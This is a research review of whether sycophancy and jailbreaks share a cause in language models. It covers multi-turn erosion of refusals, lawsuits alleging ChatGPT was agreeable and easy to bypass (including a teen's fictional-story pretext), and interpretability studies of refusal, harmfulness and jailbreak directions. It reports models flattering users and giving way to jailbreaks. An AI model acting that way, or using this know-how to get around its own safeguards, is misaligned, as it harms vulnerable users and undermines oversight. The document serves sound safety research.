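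In the last two tests, Anthropic gave the model a conversation that an older Claude model had begun and had it write the next reply as if the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.5 recovered much more often than Sonnet 4.5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but less often in conversations that might contain sycophancy. If a single tendency to accommodate explained both kinds of failure, we would expect the same model to do better on both tests. Anthropic attributes the low sycophancy scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, scored 37% on the sycophancy test. The comparison has some weaknesses, since it involves few models and Anthropic did not select the sycophancy conversations for bad replies.

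Progress has not been steady either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions on its website. Tests of the model alone can therefore understate how safe the finished product is. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media organization, tested the product itself and found that Claude kept its position on self-harm even when testers pushed back.

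### Pushback in everyday advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides a rare measurement of ordinary pressure from real users. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, because people who argue with a chatbot may also have longer conversations or more contentious problems.

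Sycophancy was much more common in conversations about relationships (25%) than overall (9%). Users also pushed back more often on this subject, in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Anthropic suggests that this contributed to the high rate. If pushback had the same effect on every subject, however, the extra pushback would account for very little of it:

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

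Most of the gap must have another cause, such as the one-sided accounts people give of their partners. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the kind of question matters far more than the type of pressure.

### Distressed users with a pretext

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also complain that users can easily get around some safeguards. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature reinforces whatever personal information users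 share. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI told the eight states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. The states' claims are allegations, and even if a court accepts them, it will not have tested whether agreeableness and weak safeguards have the same cause. Florida's case includes a statistic, reported by PPC Land, from an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio would be a sign of sycophancy only if many of those users should have been told "no."

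In the Raine case, the parents allege that their son got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying his questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT itself had suggested this exception. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court, arguing among other things that bypassing safeguards violated its terms of use. Claiming a fictional purpose is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, and a security tester could have typed the same words. But this user was allegedly a teenager in danger, whom safeguards against self-harm are meant to protect.

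A model that gives way to this pretext gives the user's earlier messages too little weight, and may not be trying to please anyone. Anthropic classifies messages about suicide that mention fiction or research as ambiguous, because novelists and researchers have legitimate questions too. In a new conversation, the stated purpose may be reasonable evidence that the request is harmless. It is much weaker evidence after the user has spoken of wanting to die. Suppose that by then the model should put the odds that the user is at risk at 1 to 1, and that a novelist is twice as likely as a person in crisis to mention a story. By Bayes' rule, the mention of a story lowers the odds only to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the user is at risk.

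OpenAI has tried to correct this error. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier distress changes the meaning of a later, ordinary-looking request. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also uses short notes about serious risks in earlier conversations, since a user can start a new chat that contains none of the warning signs.

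OpenAI has also planned to send conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models, which it says follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. One remedy may therefore help with both problems, but this would not show that they share a cause, because reasoning before answering could separately improve a model's ability to notice distress and its ability to recognize attacks.

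### Fifty replies to one harmful goal

None of these records shows what happens when someone simply keeps asking for harmful help after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) tests this on three open models. A second copy of each model plays a user who pursues one harmful goal throughout the conversation, without using codes, nonsense strings or invented characters. The user seeks either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labels each reply safe or unsafe.

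For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message on both sides, which produced 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete conversations. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 single conversations per model and request. They counted both speakers' messages, so message 11 is the model's sixth reply and message 101 is its fifty-first. The table gives the share of safe replies at each point.

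| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% over the first six replies, then to 31% over the next 45. Most of the decline happened early, as it did when users repeated an opinion in Yang and colleagues' study. The starting rates are uncertain because each model and request had only 20 starting replies, the first two from each of ten runs. A model whose true rate was 86% would give 20 safe replies in a row about 5% of the time. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the later declines.

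The models are fairly small, two requests cannot represent harmful requests in general, and Llama Guard 4 was the only judge. Salmani and Lewis also withheld the conversations to limit misuse, so other researchers cannot check whether the simulated user still resembles a real person after 50 exchanges.

### Why the latest message is not enough

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages, because a harsher or cleverer final message could explain an unsafe reply at any point. The classifier labeled many of the early messages unsafe. After 30 to 40 messages, it labeled about half or more of them safe, yet the model's replies continued to get worse. If the model responded only to how harmful the latest message was, its replies should have become safer too.

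Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that this result is limited, because a message such as "What comes next?" may look harmless to the classifier and still ask for the next step of a dangerous procedure. The influence could also run the other way, since a user who has already obtained unsafe help has less need to make blunt demands. The finding rules out openly harmful wording in the latest message as the whole explanation, but it does not show which part of the earlier conversation matters.

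Length itself may weaken the safeguards, because models use information unevenly across long texts. But extra text does not always make a model more compliant, and in Jordan's much shorter tests a harmless first question reduced compliance. Salmani and Lewis did not test neutral conversations of the same length for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of length from that of persistence.

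Another possibility is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Anthropic gives this as the reason why continuing an older model's conversation is a hard test, since Claude tries to remain consistent with text that it reads as its own. A simple calculation shows how much imitation could explain. Suppose that an unsafe reply follows a safe one 16% of the time, but that a safe reply follows an unsafe one only 7% of the time. If s is the share of safe replies at one point, the share at the next is

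0.84s + 0.07(1 − s)

Starting from 96%, this gives 48% at the sixth reply and about 30% in the long run, close to the measured averages. It was easy to choose numbers that fit, so the match is not evidence that imitation caused the decline. It does show that such a decline can happen without mounting pressure or a gradually weakening model, because both probabilities stay the same. Imitation cannot explain the first unsafe reply, since nearly every conversation began with a safe one, and copying that would have kept the model safe.

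Each new demand may make a model more accommodating, which could explain its first concession. Anthropic's data on pushback fit this idea, but its tests on older conversations suggest that a model can recover well from bad replies about suicide and still fail to correct sycophancy.

A lack of long conversations in safety training could make any of these problems worse. Salmani and Lewis note that developers mostly train models on single harmful requests. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in long conversations, which suggests that targeted work can help. But training on long conversations would not show why the model had failed before, because it could teach the model to ignore its own concessions, resist insistence or keep taking early warnings into account.

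Researchers could learn more by editing the history of a conversation that has gone wrong and regenerating the model's next reply. If imitation is responsible, replacing the model's unsafe replies with refusals should restore safety even if the user's messages stay the same. If accommodation is responsible, removing the user's insistence should help more than replacing the replies. If length is responsible, replacing the earlier exchange with neutral text of equal length should make little difference. A gradual drift from the assistant persona might look the same in all these transcripts, and researchers would have to examine the model's activations to detect it.

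## What each kind of pressure changes inside the model

A model that writes the false psychiatrist's leaflet may have failed at any of three stages. The leaflet would read the same in each case, but the model's activations should differ. The model may not have recognized that telling patients to stop sertraline overnight could hurt them. If so, its activations should look like those for a harmless request throughout. It may instead have recognized the harm but not refused, in which case the activations should look at first like those for a harmful request and later like those for a request the model is about to grant. Or it may have treated the new guideline as a question of fact and settled on the wrong answer. The change should then appear in how it ranks possible answers, and refusal may play no part.

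Models may not complete these stages in order, and one message can affect several of them. The division is still useful because if two kinds of pressure act at different stages, models are unlikely to give way to both for the same reason.

### Harm recognized but not refused

Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison mixes recognizing harm with deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by also examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

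They measured activations at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few extra tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Models refuse harmful requests much less often when these extra tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms there. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and, a few tokens later, be in the state that normally precedes a helpful answer.

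Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No." For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No." This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm, because models also use "No" to refuse. In a discussion below the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said the refusal direction has a fairly shallow effect, mostly making refusal words more likely.

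Zhao and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, including persuasion prompts. Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some kinds of attack. The researchers used this signal to build a detector, which labeled a request harmful if its activations were closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. On persuasion prompts that had worked as jailbreaks, the detector was right 75% of the time for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot harmful content, was right only 17.8% of the time. So when persuasion worked on Qwen2, the model's activations usually still registered the request as harmful, while the outside classifier usually missed the harm. This weakness could also affect Salmani and Lewis's finding that the simulated user's later messages looked safer, because they used a newer version of Llama Guard.

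By this measure, about a quarter of the successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2 may have worked by preventing the model from recognizing harm, and in the rest the failure came later. The estimate is rough because the detector only checks which group an activation is closer to, so an attack could weaken the harm signal considerably without changing the label. The estimate also pools persuasion techniques that might well act at different stages, since a claimed credential is an apparent reason to consider a request harmless and praise is not.

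Two other findings make refusal a plausible common point of failure. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, compliance rose but the harm signal hardly changed. The harmfulness direction also varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. An attack that weakens refusal could therefore work on many kinds of harmful request, while one that hides harm might have to do so separately for each kind.

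### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, asked whether different jailbreaks change a model's activations in the same way. They took 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the change that the jailbreak causes at the end of the instruction:

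jailbreak vector = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

Each average covered 282 requests, and the activations came from a middle layer. The vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in four older models that are easy to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues also computed one vector for happy versus sad statements and another for translating requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak. Both were less similar to the successful jailbreaks' vectors, so the similarity among jailbreaks doesn't come only from the tendency of all activations to lie in a narrow part of the space.

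They then took only jailbreak prompts that had worked and subtracted the vectors, including those for other types of jailbreak, while the model answered. The table shows how many prompts still worked, on average, after each of three kinds of subtraction.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors with the harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
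| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Even the vector for suffixes that look like nonsense blocked role-play and formatting attacks. The vectors also worked on three Llama models with stronger safety training, though only two or three jailbreaks succeeded often enough on those models to be tested. Subtracting the vectors lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points, so the method may have achieved some of Qwen's near-perfect resistance by weakening its other abilities.

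The middle column gives the results after Ball and colleagues first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction. The vectors then blocked far fewer attacks on the Vicuna and Qwen models, but almost as many on MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that most successful jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm, although this is not their only effect. The size of the reduction was not closely related to how often an attack succeeded. For example, a role-play attack worked on 96% of requests to Qwen with a fairly small drop in the harm signal.

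This conclusion seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harm signal often survives. The disagreement may be mostly about labels, because the drop in perceived harm that Ball and colleagues measured may partly be a drop in refusal. They computed their harmfulness direction from ordinary harmful and harmless questions, without separating harm from refusal by including harmful questions that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. They checked the direction by showing that it makes models refuse harmless questions, but the refusal direction does that too. They also note that activations at the end of the instruction partly encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the drop in perceived harm was smaller in every model except MPT.

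None of the 26 types is a persuasion technique. They include role-play, output formats, misspellings, translation and nonsense suffixes, but not flattery, prior agreement or appeals to authority. Ball and colleagues also excluded attacks that take several turns. We therefore don't know whether the vector of a persuasion prompt would resemble the others.

Successful blocking also doesn't prove that the attacks work in the same way. If a jailbreak vector points away from refusal, subtracting it strengthens refusal, which could stop an attack no matter how the attack had weakened refusal. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and found evidence that the methods work differently. They trained small classifiers to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether an attack would succeed. For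 attack types seen in training, accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three. For an unseen type, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual classifiers often did worse than guessing.

These results are compatible if attacks leave different traces in the prompt but all end up weakening refusal. That would match the third hypothesis, at least for jailbreaks, that different routes lead to a common late stage. It would not show whether a pleading patient's message reaches the same stage.

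### Recognition and execution

A more direct test is to change recognition or refusal and see whether the other follows. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, did this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They worked with attention heads, components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and began by finding the heads on which refusal depends. Let D_on be the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests in the normal model, and D_off the same difference with those heads switched off. The two axes are then roughly

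recognition axis = D_off

execution axis = D_on − D_off

The first difference should capture harm without refusal, and the second should capture what the refusal heads add when a request is harmful. The researchers fitted classifiers to these differences instead of subtracting averages, but the logic is the same.

The cosine between the axes was around −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random directions in late ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflex that links harm to refusal in early layers and then dissolves. The early part of this interpretation is doubtful because D_off enters the two axes with opposite signs, so any error in measuring it makes them look more opposed than they are. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to connect harmfulness and refusal more tightly, supports the late separation. It found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B,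 and found a similar structure in five model families.

Wu and colleagues then added the recognition axis while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a request for an effective way to silence someone. Without steering, the models read at most 27% of the prompts as harmful. With steering, the share rose to 42% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 96% for Qwen. When they read a prompt as harmful, Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time, while Llama refused less than 10% of the time and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. Recognition was clearly separate from refusal only in Llama.

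Adding the execution axis to harmless prompts, by contrast, affected Llama most. Refusals of one set of everyday instructions rose from zero to 96% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 18% for Qwen. Weakening the axis made all three models comply with most harmful requests. A model can therefore fail to refuse a request it still represents as harmful, but the experiments do not show that jailbreaks normally work this way. *HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both the harmfulness and the refusal directions before the reply begins, so some attacks may also weaken the model's recognition of harm.

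### How a wrong claim redirects an answer

When someone persuades a model of a false fact, the model usually has nothing to refuse, so the change must lie in how it selects an answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced this change through models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They used factual questions with four options. Before the options, they inserted a passage arguing for one wrong answer through logic, credibility or emotion, or a neutral sentence in the control version. They analyzed only questions that all four models answered correctly in the control version, and for each model only those where the passage changed its answer to the promoted option.

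To find the responsible components, they ran a model on the persuasive prompt but replaced one component's output with its output from the control prompt. Each component's score is

restoration = average of (probability of the correct answer after the replacement − probability before it)

Most components scored near zero. In Llama-3, replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points. The other models also had only one or a few such heads, which Sun, Kong and colleagues call decision heads.

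A decision head could evaluate the evidence for each option, or it could copy the option it attends to. To distinguish these, the researchers restored the head's attention from the control run and changed nothing else. This recovered 42 of the 47 points, so the persuasive passage works mostly by changing which option the head attends to. The activations after the layer-17 head form four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeds, the activation moves from the correct option's corner to the promoted option's corner, with no sign of a gradual loss of confidence.

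The head's attention depends mostly on a single number that each option carries in its activations. If sⱼ is this number for option j, the option's share of the attention is approximately proportional to

exp(k × sⱼ)

where k is positive and the same for every option. Suppose that k = 3, that the correct option has a value of 1.0 and that the promoted one has 0.4. The correct option then gets about six times as much attention. If the passage raises the promoted option's value to 1.4, that option gets more than three times as much attention as the correct one, and the head copies it. Sun, Kong and colleagues confirmed that the number has this effect by raising it for each option in turn, which made the models choose that option more often.

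Other heads, mostly several layers earlier, set the number. They attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and to nearby punctuation. The researchers made a version of each passage with the keywords anonymized and swapped activations between the two versions. Putting activations from the anonymized version into the persuasive run restored correct answers, while the reverse swap made the models choose the promoted answer more often. Most of the change disappeared when the researchers also held the decision heads' attention fixed, so the earlier heads act mainly through the decision heads.

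The word "persuasive" may be too strong here. In the published example, the keyword is "Nigeria," which is the wrong answer rather than a word that conveys authority or emotion. The researchers also found the same mechanism in a task with no real argument, where models picked the best of four web documents and one of them contained a planted instruction to choose it. So the heads may respond to anything that singles out an option. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that rhetoric adds little to a repeated claim, and Shapira and colleagues' view that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt.

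Based on this account, Sun, Kong and colleagues trained a very small correction to how the decision heads rank the options. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and preserved about 95% of the answers that had been correct without persuasion. Reversing the correction made the models easier to persuade. All of these findings apply only to multiple-choice tasks. A free conversation about sertraline has no list of options for a head to copy from, and the researchers leave open whether the same components matter there.

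### When the claim is the user's own opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues added a single sentence, such as "I believe the right answer is B," before multiple-choice exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with about seven billion parameters each agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates cover all questions, including those a model could not have answered without the pressure. They therefore combine cases where a model gave up a known answer with cases where it had none, which Yang and colleagues found to be very different.

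To see where the opinion takes effect, Wang, Li and colleagues estimated which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. The technique, called the logit lens, converts intermediate activations into scores for the four options. They rescaled the scores so that the favorite gets 1 and the least favored gets 0:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

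If the scores for A to D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, option A gets (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25 and option B gets 1.

In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead when the opinion was absent, and the user's answer pulled ahead when it was present. A second measure, which compared the full spread of probabilities over possible outputs, changed sharply only in later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that sycophancy begins as a shift in preference, which a deeper change in the activations then consolidates.

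The decision scores suggest that the user's stated opinion kept the model from forming a strong preference for the correct answer, so later layers had no such preference to override, even though the paper's title refers to truth being overridden. In the earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, by contrast, late layers override a correct answer that is already present. The logit lens may, however, miss a correct answer that the model has stored in some other form. The difference would matter for a remedy, because a late correction can bring back an answer only if the model has worked it out.

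To test for causation, the researchers replaced the activations of the opinion run with those of the plain run, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The opposite swap raised it to 47%. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, from which it directly computes its answer. This comes close to swapping the answers themselves, so it is weak evidence of where the sycophancy arose. A swap around layer 17 or 19 would have been more informative.

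Agreement depended more on whether the opinion was the user's own than on the user's stated expertise. Calling the user a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the prompt said "I believe" rather than "they believe", and in Llama the first-person version also changed the last layers more. This is some evidence that models tend to accommodate the person in the conversation, because a model that treated opinions only as evidence should give a professor's view the same weight whether the user is the professor or is reporting the professor's view.

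Shapira and colleagues found the opposite in newer and much larger models, which followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user. Better models may have learned to weigh sources, while small ones may be more inclined to defer to a claim simply because it comes from the user. The two studies also worded their claims differently, so testing this explanation would require giving small and large models identical prompts.

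### Late layers and middle layers

Persuasion and sycophancy appear to act at similar depths, although Sun, Kong and colleagues describe persuasion as acting in the middle layers and Wang, Li and colleagues describe sycophancy as a late-layer effect. The main decision head in Llama-3 is in layer 17, and in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B a user's opinion begins to redirect the answer between layers 16 and 19. The different descriptions are therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms.

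The match does not prove a common mechanism either. In both experiments the model answers with a letter from A to D, and earlier work on multiple-choice questions had already located the choice of a letter in middle-layer attention. So any influence on the answer, including an honest hint, might show up at about the same depth. Sun, Kong and colleagues' replacement test could easily be repeated with "I believe the right answer is B" in place of the persuasive passage. If restoring the same heads also removed the effect of the opinion, sycophancy and persuasion about facts would share at least their last step.

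### A map of control failures

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, propose that refusal failure and sycophancy belong to one of two broad types of model failure. In this type, which they call behavioral-control failures, the model represents the content adequately but does not regulate what it says. The other type, which includes hallucination and social bias, occurs when the model selects or combines its information wrongly.

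Using a method that borrows from maps of the human brain, researchers ran models on a large collection of tasks, recorded sparse autoencoder features, and grouped features that responded to similar material. For Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, this produced 270 groups, or "parcels." Language models then described each parcel based on the texts that activated it most. Parcels described as legal and moral evaluation were more active when the model refused harmful requests, while parcels for plans and concrete actions were more active when it complied. Both refusal failure and sycophancy involved larger differences in the parcels classed as behavioral control than in those classed as representation.

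The method has a serious limitation for tracing causes, because the activations come from the tokens of the answer. A refusal is about law and ethics, while a set of instructions describes steps and actions, so different parcels would be active even if the model had made the decision long before and somewhere else. Sun, Lu and colleagues' detector has the same problem. Given one refusal failure and one successful refusal, it would rank them correctly about 99% of the time, but so could a person who read the two answers. To locate the decision, they would need activations from before the first word of the answer.

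Interventions provide better evidence. Adjusting the parcels linked to refusal raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, so these parcels do influence refusal. But this result doesn't show what influences sycophancy, and membership in the same family is a weak form of similarity, because two failures can both involve parcels labeled "control" without involving the same parcels. The labels also depend on language models' judgments, which helped determine the number of parcels too, although people checked a sample of the descriptions. Gemma2-2B is a base model, not trained as an assistant, so it is an odd choice for studying how that training fails, but the researchers repeated parts of the analysis on a larger assistant model, Gemma2-9B-IT.

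### Different tasks, different measurements

The studies apply different kinds of pressure, but they also give the model different tasks and take their measurements in different places.

| Study | Pressure | Model's task | Where the main measurements come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Jailbreaks, some of them persuasive | Refuse or comply | End of the request and end of the prompt |
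| Ball and colleagues | Jailbreaks without persuasion techniques | Refuse or comply | End of the instruction, middle layer |
| Sun, Kong and colleagues | A passage arguing for a wrong answer | Pick a letter | The options and the end of the prompt |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | The user's wrong opinion | Pick a letter | Successive layers before the answer |
| Sun, Lu and colleagues | Harmful requests and, separately, sycophancy | Write an answer | The answer itself |

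In the two multiple-choice studies, the model must reply with one of four letters, so it cannot refuse, and the questions contain no harm for it to recognize. These studies therefore cannot show whether a confident opinion or a persuasive passage weakens a refusal. Zhao and colleagues and Ball and colleagues did not test insistence, pleading or flattery. These results do not establish that jailbreaks act on refusal and everyday pressure on the choice of answer, because the tasks differed and the researchers could hardly have found anything else.

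Miao and colleagues' experiment on distress comes closest to filling the gap, because they added ordinary emotion to requests and measured the refusal direction. But distress hardly ever made their models comply with harmful requests, and an adequate test needs pressure that sometimes does.

Such a test could use Llama-3.1-8B, which several of these groups have already studied. Researchers would send it the same harmful request plainly, with a false credential, with praise, and after several rounds of insistence. They would measure the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, and compare conversations where the model complied with those where it refused. A credential that works by making the request seem legitimate should lower both signals. If praise and insistence lower only the refusal signal, they act at the same stage where most of the persuasion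 attacks on Qwen2 seem to have succeeded. If both signals stay high and the model still complies, the failure happens after both measurement points, perhaps in the first words of the reply.

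## Whether sycophancy directions and refusal directions overlap

If flattery, insistence and persuasion attacks all work through one tendency to accommodate the user, a change that makes a model more sycophantic should also push its activations away from refusal. Researchers can test this by computing a direction for each behavior and measuring the angle between them. The result depends on which directions they choose, because work since 2024 has split each behavior into several directions.

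### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controls refusal. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

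The method produces a candidate direction from each layer, and researchers keep the one that changes refusal most reliably without disturbing ordinary answers. The chosen direction therefore influences refusal, but it may also encode recognition of harm, for which Zhao and colleagues later found a separate direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a narrower contrast, between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not, though the refused prompts are probably still more harmful on average.

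Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal. Some prompts involve crime, hate speech or advice that requires a professional. Others ask for something the model cannot do, leave out necessary information, or treat the model as a person. One set consists of harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each kind in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

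Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. One direction produced reminders that the model is not human, and another produced warnings about the law. The refusal rates are similar partly because of a ceiling effect, since at the reported strengths Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. At lower strengths, the directions still produced a broadly similar trade-off between the two rates.

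Removing directions revealed more of a difference between kinds of refusal. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind turned at most 14% of warranted refusals into answers, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% into answers. Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar pattern, with a small core active in many kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to one or a few. Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to have a good deal in common, but a direction computed from one kind captures only part of what they share.

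Two other papers also give reason to doubt that refusal has a single direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 matched sets of four prompts on six models. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for the matched control prompts. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal.

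A sycophancy direction could therefore be at right angles to the standard refusal direction and still oppose another refusal direction. The standard direction is also computed from openly harmful requests, which are unlike the question about sertraline. The closest of Joad and colleagues' 11 kinds is advice that requires a professional, but a model that warns the patient has not refused to answer. None of these studies computed a direction for keeping a warning in place.

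### What a sycophancy direction contains

The simplest way to find a sycophancy direction is to compare replies that agree with the user to replies that disagree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, then tested whether the direction captured sycophancy or just agreement. The user took opposite sides of a topic in separate conversations, for example saying in one that cats are better than dogs and in the other that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees both times has no stable opinion on the topic.

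On topics of this kind, Llama agreed 93% of the time, and steering against the direction cut its agreement by 89%. The same steering cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. The direction thus affects empty agreement far more than well-founded agreement, but it contains some of both. This matters for any comparison with refusal because refusing is a way of saying no, so a direction for agreement in general might point away from refusal even if it had nothing to do with pleasing the user. *Who's asking?* (2024) gives a reason to worry about this, since vectors trained to make a model answer "Yes" resembled one another whatever the question was about.

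In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviors that a single direction could easily mix: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the model knew. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, agreeing is sycophantic, whereas agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine. The model can also praise the user in either case.

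In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30, so a cosine measured at one layer may not hold at others. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions, with cosines below 0.2.

Researchers confirmed by steering that they could change the behaviors separately. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed each of the other two behaviors by no more than about one point on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and the other behaviors by at most 7.9 points. The behaviors were also separable, though less cleanly, on harder questions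 about common misconceptions.

These directions may partly reflect the content of a reply rather than its cause. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured activations at the end of the sentence, and in their data sycophantic agreement always repeats a false claim while genuine agreement repeats a true one, so a direction for falsehood would separate the two. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that its sycophancy direction overlapped little with known directions for truthfulness, which is some evidence against this explanation. It also found that the attention heads where steering worked best attended particularly to the user's expressions of doubt.

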